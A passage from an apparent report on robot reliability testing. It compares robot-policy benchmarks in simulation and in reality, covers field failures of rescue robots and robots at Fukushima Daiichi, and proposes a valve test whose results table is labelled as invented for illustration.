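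Results on LIBERO-PRO are much worse. π0.5 still succeeds about 96% of the time when the objects look different or the instruction is reworded, but only 20.8% of the time when the objects are moved and 0.8% when the task itself changes. NEO-VLA succeeds 3.0% of the time when the objects are moved and 6.3% when the task changes. OpenVLA, an older policy, fails every time in both cases.

Both tests rearrange the scene, but π0.5 scores 84.5% on one and 20.8% on the other, probably because they rearrange it by different amounts or in different ways. A claim that a policy is "robust to layout" therefore means little without details of how far the objects moved.

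A good score in normal conditions does not predict a good score in changed ones. On another simulated test, RoboTwin 2.0, Fan and colleagues list FastWAM ahead of NEO-VLA in clean scenes, at 77.8% to 75.8%. In randomised scenes, FastWAM drops to 1.9%, while NEO-VLA drops only to 69.4%.

### The same episode with and without the change

In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched episodes across conditions, so that harder episodes could not explain why a robot failed more often in, say, dim light. They ran GR00T N1.5, a VLA from the chipmaker NVIDIA, through 80 episodes of four simulated kitchen tasks, such as washing lettuce and stacking bowls in a cabinet. They then repeated every episode under 12 changed conditions, with the same objects, starting state and random seed, for 1,040 runs in all. Without any change, the policy succeeded in 59 of the 80 episodes.

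| What changes | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred camera images | 44/80 | 18/80 | 0/80 |
| Robot's starting position, typically off by 2, 5 or 10 cm and turned slightly | 53/80 | 47/80 | 38/80 |
| Outside camera turned by up to 2°, 6° or 10° | 59/80 | 44/80 | 48/80 |
| Light cut to 80%, 60% or 40% | 58/80 | 61/80 | 57/80 |

Blur hurt performance by far the most, which is worrying for disaster work because smoke or water on a lens would also degrade the picture. But the severity levels are not comparable across rows, so severe blur may be a bigger change than severe dimming.

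Matching also makes it easier to tell a real effect from chance. With the medium camera change, 27 outcomes differed from the original run, and 21 of them went from success to failure. If the camera made no overall difference, each changed outcome would be equally likely to be a new failure or a new success, and a split at least this lopsided towards failure would occur only 0.3% of the time. With the severe dimming, 18 outcomes differed, and the split of ten new failures to eight new successes could easily be chance.

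The mildest camera change left the total at 59 successes, but four episodes changed from success to failure and four changed the other way. With the same seed, the policy repeats its actions if nothing else changes, so the small turn of the camera must have altered those eight outcomes. Some episodes are evidently so close to the line between success and failure that almost any disturbance can change the result. With one attempt at a task per day, as at the DRC Finals, a robot in that position would look either capable or incapable depending on a small disturbance.

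The test also records how far the robot got through the task. Mild blur and the medium change in camera angle each reduced the number of successes by 15 overall. Among episodes that newly failed, 36% of those with mild blur ended before the robot completed its first step, compared with 19% of those with the camera change. With severe blur, every new failure came before the first step was complete. A developer could use this record to work out whether the policy was failing to find the object or dropping it later.

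These results cover one policy on tasks it was already good at. Wang and colleagues screened 16 tasks and kept the four in which the policy succeeded at least 12 times out of 20. The screening makes sense because a policy that always fails cannot get worse, but it leaves out most of the kitchen tasks. They also tried two other vision-language-action models, which succeeded in one and two of 40 normal episodes, too few to measure a decline.

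### New tasks cost more than new scenery

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) come closer to the DRC's subject in *LocoManiLab*, because their simulated robot is a humanoid that has to walk as well as use its hands. They trained 12 policies on household and office tasks and tested them on 234 tasks, some of which were new or set in new rooms. In a separate test, they kept the familiar tasks but changed the visual conditions. The strongest setting altered textures, lighting, camera and lens, recoloured the robot and added clutter. The table shows the four policies with the best overall results.

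| Policy | Familiar tasks | Familiar tasks, strongest visual changes | New tasks, familiar rooms | New tasks, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XR-1 | 80% | 55% | 25% | 8% |
| DM0.5 | 78% | 63% | 17% | 15% |
| π0.5 | 68% | 56% | 13% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 68% | 40% | 12% | 6% |

All four lost far more performance on new tasks than on changed scenery. Some of the new tasks may also be harder in themselves, which would exaggerate the effect of novelty, but that probably doesn't fully explain a fall from 80% to 25%. Developers who report results only for visual changes are therefore testing the easier kind of unfamiliarity.

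The ranking of the policies also depends on the test. XR-1 leads on familiar tasks, and DM0.5 leads when the scenery changes strongly. DM0.5 also leads in new rooms, by 17 successes to nine, but that test has only 11 tasks with ten trials each, so the lead could be luck. The new rooms always came with new tasks, so the effect of the room alone can't be measured. The visual settings also combine several changes, so it is unclear whether the camera or the clutter lowered performance.

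LocoManiLab also records falls, which a success rate can miss. Each policy sends its commands to a second program, the whole-body controller, which keeps the robot balanced. Wang and colleagues tested two policies with five controllers and counted falls only in successful episodes. With the worst combination, the robot fell in 23% of those episodes.

### Choosing the next real trial

Real trials take time, so testers need to choose them well. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained π0 further on three tabletop tasks: lifting a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a block inside. As a starting point, they tested it on a real robot arm at every workable combination of 121 object positions, three table heights and three camera positions. This took 2,331 trials of about a minute each,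 or 39 hours. By comparison, the 23 robots at the DRC Finals could have made at most 368 task attempts between them.

Object position affected the score most, followed by camera position and then table height. But the objects were moved about 6 inches and the camera 2.5 feet, while the table height changed by only an inch. The ranking applies to changes of those sizes, and a much taller table might have affected the score most.

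When two factors changed together, the loss was roughly the sum of the losses from each factor alone. If this holds for other robots, testers could measure each factor separately and predict the effect of many combinations. Assuming this would be risky for a robot near its limits, which may be able to cope with a stiff valve or a poor grip but not both.

Liao and colleagues then used the full results to find out how few trials would have been enough. Their method works as follows:

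1. Run 30 trials in randomly chosen conditions.
2. Train a statistical model to predict the score in every condition, including those not yet tested. The version that worked best overall was a group of neural networks, each trained on the same results from a different random start.
3. Run the next trial where the networks are individually confident but disagree with one another. If they all predict failure in a far corner of the table, another trial there adds little. If half predict success and half predict failure, the result will prove some of them wrong.
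4. Add the result, retrain the model and repeat until the budget of 100 trials runs out.

This method typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. The team looked up stored results instead of running each chosen trial, so they have not yet shown this reduction in a live test, where lighting or wear might change during the trials.

The method's scores do not measure reliability. Liao and colleagues ran each condition once and assumed that a repeat would give the same result, which matched what they had observed. They also gave partial credit, for instance for moving the hand close to the block. The formula for a flawless record would not work on the chosen trials, because the method selects conditions with uncertain outcomes. The method also assumes that similar conditions give similar results, so it could miss an isolated failure, such as one caused by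 glare that appears from only one angle.

### Blind comparisons between laboratories

All of these tests confine a policy to tasks that one team selected. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven institutions chose their own tasks, using the same model of robot arm. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random and did not reveal which they were. The evaluator arranged a scene and wrote an instruction, which might involve unplugging, dusting or taking off a cap. They ran both policies from the same starting arrangement, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100 and recorded which they preferred.

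A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability score, *a* for policy A and *b* for policy B, and assumes that

chance that evaluators prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*))

A computer then finds the scores that make the recorded preferences most likely. If A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, evaluators should prefer A about 75% of the time. Two policies that evaluators never compared directly can still be compared if both were tested against some of the same other policies.

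Some tasks separate policies better than others, which the basic model does not account for. If a task is so easy that both policies succeed, or so hard that both fail, the comparison reveals little about their ability. Atreya and colleagues therefore added estimates of task difficulty and of how well each policy suits different kinds of task, both inferred from the preferences.

A ranking is still not a success rate. Suppose that an evaluator prefers whichever policy succeeds and that we leave out comparisons where both succeed or both fail:

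| | A's success rate | B's success rate | Share of the remaining comparisons that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of policies | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Second pair of policies | 10% | 1.2% | 90% |

The Bradley–Terry model would put the same distance between the policies in both pairs, even though the winner of the first pair might be worth buying and the winner of the second fails nine times out of ten.

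Evaluators' preferences also reflect more than success. They disagreed with the progress scores in 11% of comparisons, often because both policies got equally far and the evaluator liked the quicker or more decisive one. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both measures. The progress scores are closer to what matters to a buyer.

To check the ranking, evaluators ran all seven policies on every task, 4,284 runs in total. The ranking from the 612 blind comparisons matched the order from these runs better than a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the full set of runs used the same scenes and included the compared runs. It is still good evidence that testing on a few fixed tasks can misrank policies meant for general use.

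Atreya and colleagues cite the DRC Finals among the centralised contests that test only a narrow set of tasks or take place on a fixed date. Their method covers far more variety, and blind testing keeps a team's reputation from influencing the result. But they concede that it is poorly suited to changing one condition at a time, so if a policy drops in the ranking, it is impossible to tell from the preferences alone whether the lighting or the layout caused it.

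### Where simulation and reality part

Many of these figures come from simulators, so they are useful only if simulated results predict real ones. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes an unusually careful check of this by a robotics company. The company's engineers replayed recorded commands and tuned the simulated arm until its path matched the real arm's to within millimetres. They then trained a policy on real demonstrations only and ran it on eight tasks, both in simulation and on the real robot.

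The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.84 for progress and 0.74 for full success, where 1 would mean the results fell on a straight line. On the five easier tasks, the correlation for success was 0.96. Eight tasks are too few for a precise figure. If they were a random sample, 0.74 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95.

A perfect correlation would not mean that the success rates agreed. If every simulated rate were half the real one, the correlation would still be 1. The real robot put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of trials, and the simulated one never did. X Square Robot attributes this to the simulated robot needing several tries at most things. It could keep trying to pick up a spoon, but glasses that it placed badly might fold up into a position the policy had never encountered.

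Tuning the arm's path does not determine what happens when the hand touches something, and the tasks where simulation and reality agree least all depend on precise contact. Testers also cannot correct simulated scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the errors do not always go in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid completed its obstacle course every time in simulation but only six times in ten in reality.

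X Square Robot's check also covers only one policy, the company's own. It shows how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for that policy, rather than which of several policies is best. LocoManiLab has some evidence on the second question. Wang and colleagues compared three policies on opening a fridge, carrying a cup and handling boxes on a conveyor:

| Policy | Average in simulation | Average on the real humanoid |
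|---|---|---|
| XR-1 | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Fast-WAM | 50.0% | 46.7% |

The three policies ranked in the same order in simulation and in real trials, but that would happen by chance one time in six. Each real average comes from 30 trials, and second and third place differ by only two successes. The gaps between simulated and real results were also larger on individual tasks than in the averages, and they ran in both directions. Fast-WAM carried the cup in 85% of simulated trials and 50% of real ones, but handled the conveyor in 20% of simulated trials and 50% of real ones. The team also trained separate versions of the policies for the two settings, so no single network was tested in both. On this evidence, simulation is a reasonable way to choose which policies to test on a real robot, but a poor way to estimate how often that robot will fail.

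### Small forces and cheap failures

The DRC tested far fewer conditions than these newer methods do, but it included some that they mostly leave out. Its robots had to carry their own weight over rubble, cut through drywall and get out of a vehicle. Most of the newer tests involve light objects within arm's reach, and they vary what the robot sees and where objects are much more often than physical resistance. In its 2013 simulated contest, DARPA varied the stiffness of the valve and the quality of the radio link. LIBERO-Plus and RoboCasa-Shift vary neither. X2Real can change an object's friction along with its material, but it does not test a failing radio link.

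Failure also has milder consequences in these tests. Liao and colleagues' operator could reset the table within the minute that each trial took. X Square Robot counted a spoon in a bowl as a success even if the robot had fumbled it ten times, while a DRC robot that fell lost at least ten minutes and perhaps the use of an arm. In RoboArena, a trained evaluator screens out dangerous policies before the comparisons start and can step in before the robot damages itself. This screening is sensible in a laboratory, but it removes some of the failures that a fire service would most want to count.

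These differences limit what a buyer can infer. If moving a camera halves a policy's success rate, the buyer has good reason to worry about using it in a damaged building. But an unchanged success rate is little evidence that the policy could free a rusted valve or survive a fall.

### Training on the test

The objection to RoboCupRescue's published lanes, that developers can train on the test, also applies here. If they know the test will turn the camera by up to 10°, they can train on angles up to 10°, and a high score is then weak evidence of how the policy will handle any change outside that range.

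But such training may not work. Emukpere and colleagues put five objects on a simulated table and told a robot arm to grasp one of them. They trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, on the same range of positions as in the test. With objects confined to small regions, it succeeded 90% of the time. When objects could be anywhere on the table, it succeeded 2% of the time, even after 100,000 demonstrations. The larger π0.5 reached only 6%. The task was feasible, because the programs that produced the demonstrations, which had the exact position of every object, succeeded in at least 85% of attempts.

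But that reply is weak as a general defence. The door-opening policy DoorMan improved greatly in simulation when its developers varied colours and lighting during training. Some kinds of variation are evidently much easier to learn than others, and a test of only the easy kinds would soon lose its value.

X Square Robot separates training from testing by recording demonstrations in a plain green booth and generating new combinations of objects, layouts and instructions for the test. Its best policy succeeded in 53.9% of trials under conditions like those in training and 34.3% under new ones. On the door-opening task, its success rate fell from 90% to 2.5%. Developers cannot memorise the test settings before they are generated, but they can use the published rules to generate similar ones for training.

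Evaluators in RoboArena make up their own tasks, so developers have no fixed list to train on. Atreya and colleagues still warn that developers may learn to please the evaluators, as they have in crowd-sourced rankings of language models.

A stronger safeguard is to withhold particular combinations of object and location. In another experiment, Emukpere and colleagues divided the table into five regions and trained SmolVLA with each object in only three of them, so that training still covered every object and every region. The policy succeeded in 44% of trials with familiar pairings and in none with withheld pairings. The arm reached the right object's vicinity in every familiar trial but in only 2% of withheld trials, although it still grasped something in 31% of the latter. The policy had learned to grasp, but it used the instruction to select a place on the table rather than an object.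 Organisers could publish this design and still change which pairings they withhold, but they would need to control the training data, which is rarely possible with a large VLA.

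## Robots in real disasters and at Fukushima Daiichi

Real disasters expose robots to conditions that testers did not think to include. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, has studied robots at disasters since the World Trade Center collapsed in September 2001. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) reports that small robots went 5 to 20 metres into the rubble there, compared with 2 metres for a camera on a pole. Operators controlled all of them remotely. The robots found human remains but no survivors. Some of the gaps they searched were too small for a person or a search dog, so a robot the size of the DRC's humanoids would not have fit.

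### How long robots last in the field

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combines ten studies of 15 models of ground robot used in search and rescue or by the military. One study covers the World Trade Center response, another follows 13 robots through two years of regular use, and the other eight are field tests. The robots averaged 6 to 20 hours between failures. In one study, 35 failures occurred in 32 days.

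A one-hour run would usually miss failures this far apart. If they occur at random, the formula applied earlier to a humanoid's 40-minute walk gives these chances of finishing a mission without one:

| Length of mission | If the robot fails every 6 hours | If the robot fails every 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, as at the DRC Finals | 85% | 95% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 67% |
| 24 hours | 2% | 30% |

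These robots are more than 20 years old, and newer ones may last longer, although WPI-CMU's Atlas was not clearly more durable in 2015.

Breakdowns matter less if somebody can reach the robot. In *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, Carlson (2004) found that crews could repair two-thirds of failures on the spot in the studies that recorded this. If that holds for a robot that fails every 6 hours on average, it will have a failure that crews can't repair on the spot every 18 hours. Its chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without such a failure is 64%, compared with 26% for getting through without any failure. In a contaminated building that nobody can enter to make repairs, the 26% figure applies. In one study, 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until somebody repaired the robot.

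The main cause of failure varied between studies. In one, half of the failures were in the effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on objects, such as tracks and grippers. In another, 54% were in the control system. Carlson also lists short radio range and too little bandwidth among the common problems, along with parts "designed and tested for a narrow range of environmental conditions". The robots and their jobs differed too much between studies to combine these figures into a single breakdown by hardware, communications and people.

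In an interview, *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, Murphy says she reviewed 34 disasters and found 13 failures that ended a robot's mission, with human error responsible in about 51% of cases. No whole number out of 13 comes to 51%, so the percentage is either approximate or based on a larger set of failures. Murphy attributes much of this error to the robots' designers rather than their operators. This is consistent with the view of Atkeson and colleagues that better interfaces would prevent many operator errors.

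Most errors do not end a mission. Murphy, Manzini and Peres, in *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, recorded 51 human errors in 34 drone missions after Hurricane Ian in 2022, or 1.5 per mission. None directly caused a drone to fail, although the errors did lead to four failures of other kinds. Similarly, IHMC's list of 19 errors from the DRC includes only two falls. However, drones over a flooded town have far more room for error than a robot on a staircase, so the drone proportions may not apply to ground robots.

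### Fukushima Daiichi after the accident

Japan developed robots for nuclear emergencies after a 1999 accident at a fuel plant, but they could not work when needed in March 2011, according to *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* (Kawatsuma, Fukushima and Okada, 2012). Fukushima Daiichi's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), relied at first on machines from elsewhere. Warrior, a 222 kg American robot, vacuumed the Unit 3 reactor building in June 2011 and cleared obstacles there in November (TEPCO, 2016).

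Quince, a Japanese rescue robot on tracks, was better prepared than most. It was waterproof, dustproof and able to survive a two-metre drop. Its developers had demonstrated it in March 2011 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas, according to fuRo's *Quince*. Engineers then spent two months adapting it for Fukushima and replaced its radio link with a cable. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in October the cable snagged on the third floor of the Unit 2 reactor building, stranding the robot.

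The part that failed was therefore one engineers had added for the site. The demonstration in Texas presumably took place before the change, in which case it could not have exposed the problem. A cable was still a reasonable choice for a building with thick concrete walls. TEPCO kept it, but had later versions of the robot wind it automatically and carry a backup radio. The DRC Finals banned cables, so they could not have shown which robots would cope with one.

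TEPCO lost more robots when it began sending them into the containment vessels, the sealed structures around the reactors. CIO's *Robotics industry learns from successes, failures* reports that a robot called Scorpion got stuck while measuring temperature and radiation, and the crew cut its cable and abandoned it. It also mentions a snake-like robot lost in 2015, one caught in a floor grating and one whose camera failed because of radiation, though some of these may be the same machine. After the grating incident, TEPCO said future robots would carry a laser to detect obstacles and openings.

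Sometimes the site changed while a crew was preparing. In February 2021, an earthquake lowered the water level inside a containment vessel that engineers were about to investigate. *Detailed Investigation inside Primary Containment Vessel* (2022) reports that the engineers had already trained for their original plan, but stopped work on site and changed the plan in March.

### Less than a gram of fuel debris

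The hardest job at the plant is removing the melted fuel. TEPCO meant to take a first sample from Unit 2 in 2021 but postponed the work three times, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Fukushima Nuclear Fuel Debris Removal Halted Again Due to Camera Malfunction*. TEPCO built a telescopic device that reached about 22 metres, with tongs hanging from the end, and planned to start sampling on 22 August 2024.

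On that day, workers noticed they had lined up the five pipes used to push the device in the wrong order. Times Colonist's *A robot resumes mission to retrieve a piece of melted fuel* reports that they could not correct this within their time limit for radiation exposure, so TEPCO suspended the job. A DRC team that made the same mistake would have lost a few minutes.

The device went in during September, but on the 17th two of its four cameras stopped sending usable pictures. TEPCO's *Replacing the Cameras for the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024) gives high radiation as a probable cause. Engineers switched the cameras off and on in a less radioactive area and later tried a higher voltage, but neither worked. They then used a copy of the device's housing to check whether workers could change the cameras by hand while wearing cotton gloves and three layers of rubber gloves. The American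 Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024) reports that TEPCO replaced the cameras and restarted the work in late October.

It completed the first retrieval on 7 November, 11 weeks after the planned start. The job should have taken two weeks. The second retrieval, on 22 April 2025, brought out 0.187 grams, according to *Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval at Unit 2 Reactor Building* (2025), a summary from Japan's economy ministry (METI). The total so far is about 0.9 grams.

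### An arm that passed its tests

For the next stage, TEPCO prepared a 4.6-tonne robotic arm that has to pass through an opening with 10 to 20 mm to spare. Engineers rehearsed on full-size copies of the opening at a test centre in Naraha and turned the movements that worked into programs for the real arm. TEPCO had only one site to prepare for, so it wanted to train for that specific site, whereas benchmark designers worry about teams training on the test.

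TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (February 2026), a progress report, lists 16 kinds of performance test as complete. They include cutting away obstructions, changing cameras remotely and pulling the arm out after a simulated motor failure. Separate radiation tests found that the original cameras did not meet their manufacturer's specification. TEPCO could not get spares, so it replaced some of them with a model it had used before. The new cameras met their specification but were rated for less radiation than TEPCO expected, so a second robot would have to replace them during the work. If TEPCO had tested only in Naraha, where there is no such radiation, it might not have found the problem until the cameras were inside the reactor.

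The arm then failed a check at the plant, before entering the containment vessel, because the brake on its third joint would not release. According to TEPCO's July edition of the same report, engineers had replaced the joint drives during maintenance in Naraha, then tested them separately and in the assembled arm. After the failure, they found no electrical fault and could not free the brake by shaking it, so they concluded that the motor needed replacing. The faulty part had been installed after most of the arm's 16 completed tests, so those tests could not rule out a fault in it.

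TEPCO had planned to start the investigation in summer but inserted the arm on 2 October. Jiji Press's *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that the work should last about half a year. TEPCO expects to collect a few more grams of debris in 2027.

### Drones through a 14 cm pipe

In March 2026, TEPCO surveyed the inside of Unit 3 with 95-gram drones that entered through the only available opening, a pipe about 14 cm across. TEPCO's *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026) describes a plan that allowed for surprises. Two of the six drones were spares, the first flights in each area tested how far the radio would reach, and TEPCO left four of the 11 days open to respond to what the earlier flights found.

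The survey was largely a success. The drones filmed enough to build a 3D model of much of the interior, and TEPCO estimates that one briefly flew inside the reactor pressure vessel, through a hole in the bottom. But none could survey the south-east side of the space around the vessel's concrete support. TEPCO plans to improve the radio and try again.

Radiation probably did not limit the flights. At the highest level TEPCO estimated, 7.5 grays per hour, a ten-minute flight adds 1.25 grays, and each drone could tolerate 200 grays. A drone that could navigate by itself and return to radio range might have covered the side that the flights missed. This is one of the clearer cases where a learned policy could help at Fukushima, though better software would not have helped with the jammed brake.

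The government and TEPCO intend to use AI-controlled robots. Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, relays a Nikkei report that they will set up a consortium with companies and universities. Candidate robots include survey drones and pipe-cutting arms. TEPCO does not plan to begin large-scale debris removal at Unit 3 until fiscal 2037, so there is time for testing.

Humanoids are further from doing this kind of work. There seems to be no published record of a humanoid doing a job in a real emergency in 2025 or 2026. The firefighting in Beijing was a contest, the US Army's event in Virginia was a demonstration, and RoboScout's four-legged Spot robots searched a simulated disaster.

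### The course and the field compared

| Condition | DRC Finals | Real sites | How to test it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubble | Debris in marked positions, or blocks that stayed put | Loose, unstable, with gaps inside | Loose debris on a course; a collapsing building only in simulation |
| Dust, smoke and darkness | Daylight and clear air | Dark inside the containment vessels; smoke in fires | On a course |
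| Water | None | Partly flooded reactors; the level can change | On a course, with waterproofing tests for parts |
| Layout | Mostly published in advance | Unknown, or different from the plans | On a course the teams have not seen |
| Way in | A door for people | A 14 cm pipe; a gap of 10–20 mm | On a copy, once the site is known |
| Length of work | One hour | Days to months | Long runs on a course, and endurance tests of parts |
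| Radiation | None | Up to about 7.5 grays per hour in Unit 3 | Radiation tests of parts |
| Help for a stuck robot | The team, after a ten-minute penalty | Nobody, or workers with strict time limits | A rule against touching the robot |

Several of these differences would be easy to remove. Other contests have already used smoke, secret courses and a ban on helping fallen robots. Darkness is very easy to add, and it may hinder a learned policy that relies on cameras much more than it hinders an operator with a good map.

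Rubble is more difficult. At the Finals, Atkeson and colleagues found that shuffling through the debris on two legs was unreliable because the feet jammed, and that picking up the pieces took too long. They consider it an open question which mix of wheels, tracks and limbs would suit the rubble of a collapsed building. Organisers could tip out a new pile for each run to test robots on ground that moves, but the piles would differ in difficulty, so single runs on different piles would be a poor way to compare robots.

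No test course that people can safely rebuild every hour can reproduce a deep collapse. A simulator can collapse thousands of virtual buildings, but its results depend on how broken concrete slides and catches, and simulators model contact worse than anything else. Murphy's account of the 2007 Crandall Canyon mine disaster, in UST Media's *In conversation*, shows some of what designers would have to anticipate. The robot had to enter through a borehole 22 cm wide and deal with water and mine waste.

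Tests of single parts are better suited to long missions. Suppose that engineers run ten joint motors on a bench for 500 hours each and none fails. At 95% confidence, and assuming a constant failure rate, the average time between failures is at least

5,000 / 3.0 = 1,670 hours

per motor, or about 280 hours for an arm with six of them. That takes three weeks and no test course. But the constant rate is a strong assumption. A motor with a manufacturing fault may fail on its first day, and a bench test of ten others would not reveal it.

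Testers learn of some conditions only after they occur. They could have included a falling water level before 2021, but they would have had to choose it from hundreds of possible changes. They can, however, add each failure to later tests. After the pipe mix-up, TEPCO built a mock-up of the installation work and trained its crew on it, and the camera failures of 2024 led to the radiation tests of the new arm.

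### The case for test courses

Real disasters are too rare and too different from one another to replace tests. Murphy's *Participant Observer Ethnography in Disaster Robotics* draws on 30 disasters between 2001 and 2022. If a robot were sent to every one and attempted one mission at each, it would need about 20 years to collect the 29 straight successes that support a 90% success rate, and its developers would have replaced it long before then. More missions per disaster would help, but missions at the same site share weather, crew and rubble.

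The disasters also cannot be treated as a single experiment. *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning* counts more than 30 types of robotic technology at Fukushima alone, so there are few results for any one of them. Murphy's 13 mission-ending failures in 34 disasters are not a failure rate, because a single disaster can involve dozens of missions. Nobody can rerun a disaster with a second robot to see whether it would have done better.

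Murphy argues that watching crews at work may be the only practical and ethical way to study robots at a disaster. She also told UST Media that taking an untried robot to a disaster would normally be unethical, since rescuers have no time for a machine that may not work.

A robot's failure on a test course is stronger evidence than its success. A fire service can safely assume that a robot that cannot climb dry, well-lit stairs of a known height will not manage wet ones in the dark. But Quince and the Unit 2 arm both did well in tests and then failed for reasons the tests had not covered. Regular use of a course also prepares crews for emergencies, a benefit that scores don't measure. Kawatsuma and colleagues stress the need for an organised emergency response before an accident happens, and crews that practise every year are more likely to have a working robot, and people who can operate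 it, when they need one.

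## What a reliability benchmark built from the Robotics Challenge would need

Real disasters can't supply enough trials, so the benchmark has to use test courses. The tests so far differ widely in what they hid, how often they repeated a trial, and how they treated failure.

| Test | Hidden from developers | What varied | Attempts per system | Human help | How failure counted | Same robot for all? |
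|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC simulation, 2013 | Exact settings | Layout, friction, radio link | 5 per task | Operators | Fewer points | Yes |
| DRC Trials, 2013 | Little | Little | 1 per task | Operators; physical help cost a point | Partial credit | No |
| DRC Finals, 2015 | Surprise task | Surprise task | 2 runs, better one counted | Operators; resets | No point for the task | Seven of 23 teams |
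| LAGR | Each course | Course | Monthly tests | None | Lower speed ratio | Yes |
| Learning Locomotion | New boards | Boards and their tilt | Monthly tests | None | Missed target | Yes |
| Subterranean Challenge | Course | Terrain, objects | 1 prize run | Operator; nobody could enter | Missed finds | No |
| Triage Challenge, 2026 | Layout, casualties | Scenario | 1 deciding round | Operators could steer | Lower score | No |
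| NIST and ASTM tests | Nothing | Height, angle, terrain | 10–30 per test | Operator; touching the robot was a fault | Lower success rate | No |
| RoboCupRescue, 2026 | Maze | Tilt, obstacles | Up to 10 crossings per lane trial | Operators for fewer points; resets | Lost time and points | No |
| Beijing firefighting, 2026 | Hazard positions, open valves | Those, plus the weather | Apparently 1 | Operators for half marks | Lost points | No |
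| RoboArena | Evaluators' tasks | Scene, objects, instruction | About 175 blind runs | None | Lower progress score | Yes |

Testers ran the most trials where failure had minor consequences, such as on a tabletop or a few square metres of timber. When they hid a whole mine or disaster scene, one run or round decided the result.

LAGR and Learning Locomotion could run tests often because developers sent only their software. LAGR had at least 27 numbered tests, according to NIST, which supplied software for some of them.

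Each test lacks something a fire service would need. NIST's forms give a success rate and count any help as a fault, but developers can practise on the same equipment. LAGR hid its courses but measured speed. RoboArena has hidden tasks and many runs, but it ranks policies for a robot arm, which does not have to stand up. One benchmark could include all the missing features, though, and a single task is enough to show how.

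### A redesigned valve test

Testers could rebuild the DRC's valve task for a learned policy working without an operator. They would vary six factors, publish two settings of each and keep other settings secret.

| Factor | Published settings | Examples of held-out settings |
|---|---|---|
| Valve type | The DRC's 26 cm hand-wheel with four spokes; a lever that turns 90° | A T-shaped handle; a wheel with a solid face |
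| Height | 0.9 m; 1.2 m | 0.5 m; 1.6 m |
| Stiffness | 5 or 10 newton-metres to turn | 15 newton-metres; a valve that sticks and then frees |
| Lighting | Bright and even; dim and even | A lamp behind the valve; a moving torch beam |
| Floor | Flat; a 10° ramp | Gravel; diagonal rails |
| Approach | Clear; a barrel on the left | A pipe across the front at waist height |

The published settings allow 64 combinations, which developers can build and practise on. The test then runs as follows:

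1. The developers hand over the robot and its software, and nobody changes either until the test ends. NIST similarly advises testers to freeze a robot's configuration for a whole set of tests, so that a team cannot fit one arm for reaching and another for lifting.
2. A computer draws the settings for 60 rounds. Each round has one familiar trial, using only published settings, and one unfamiliar trial, in random order. A battery that fades during the day then affects both kinds about equally.
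3. In 30 of the unfamiliar trials, the valve is a published type, but two other factors take held-out values. In the other 30, only the valve type is new. This separates a changed factor from a new object.
4. Testers spread the rounds over three days and two copies of the robot, because ten trials in one morning share too much.

The robot succeeds if it turns the valve fully within four minutes without breaking it, then returns to a marked square by itself. For the hand-wheel, the DRC's full turn is still a good criterion. Requiring the return would detect a robot that collapses after turning the valve, much as IHMC's robot collapsed after scoring its last point at the Finals.

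A failed trial goes into one of three groups. In a safe stop, the robot gives up by itself, stays upright and reports that it needs help. In a harmful failure, it falls or damages itself, the valve or its surroundings. The remaining failures are harmless but unreported, as when the robot keeps groping beside the valve until time runs out. Testers separately count the trials after which people had to move the robot. **All the results in this table are invented for illustration.**

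| Invented results | Familiar | Changed factors | New valve type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Successes | 54 (90%) | 24 (80%) | 15 (50%) |
| Lower bound at 95% confidence | 81% | 64% | 34% |
| Safe stops | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Harmless failures without a safe stop | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Harmful failures | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Trials after which people moved the robot | 2 | 2 | 6 |

This imaginary robot succeeds in 39 of the 60 unfamiliar trials, or 65%, with a lower bound of 54%. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 39. The combined 65% depends on splitting the trials equally between changed factors and new valves, so testers should also publish the success rate for each group.

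A buyer could learn more from the failures than from the gap. The robot stopped safely in four of its six failures in familiar settings, but in only four of 15 with new valves. These numbers are small, but the robot may be worse at detecting problems where they are more likely. Harmful failures occurred in five of the 60 unfamiliar trials, and at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 17%, which alone might lead a plant manager to reject the robot.

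The gap would partly reflect difficulty, because a low, stiff valve on gravel is harder to turn as well as less familiar. A skilled operator could check for this by driving the same robot through the same settings. If the operator's success rate fell by five points, about 20 of the 25 points would probably be due to the policy's trouble with unfamiliar settings. The correction is rough because operators also find unfamiliar valves harder, but without it a developer could blame the whole gap on difficulty.

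### Stopping when the answer is clear

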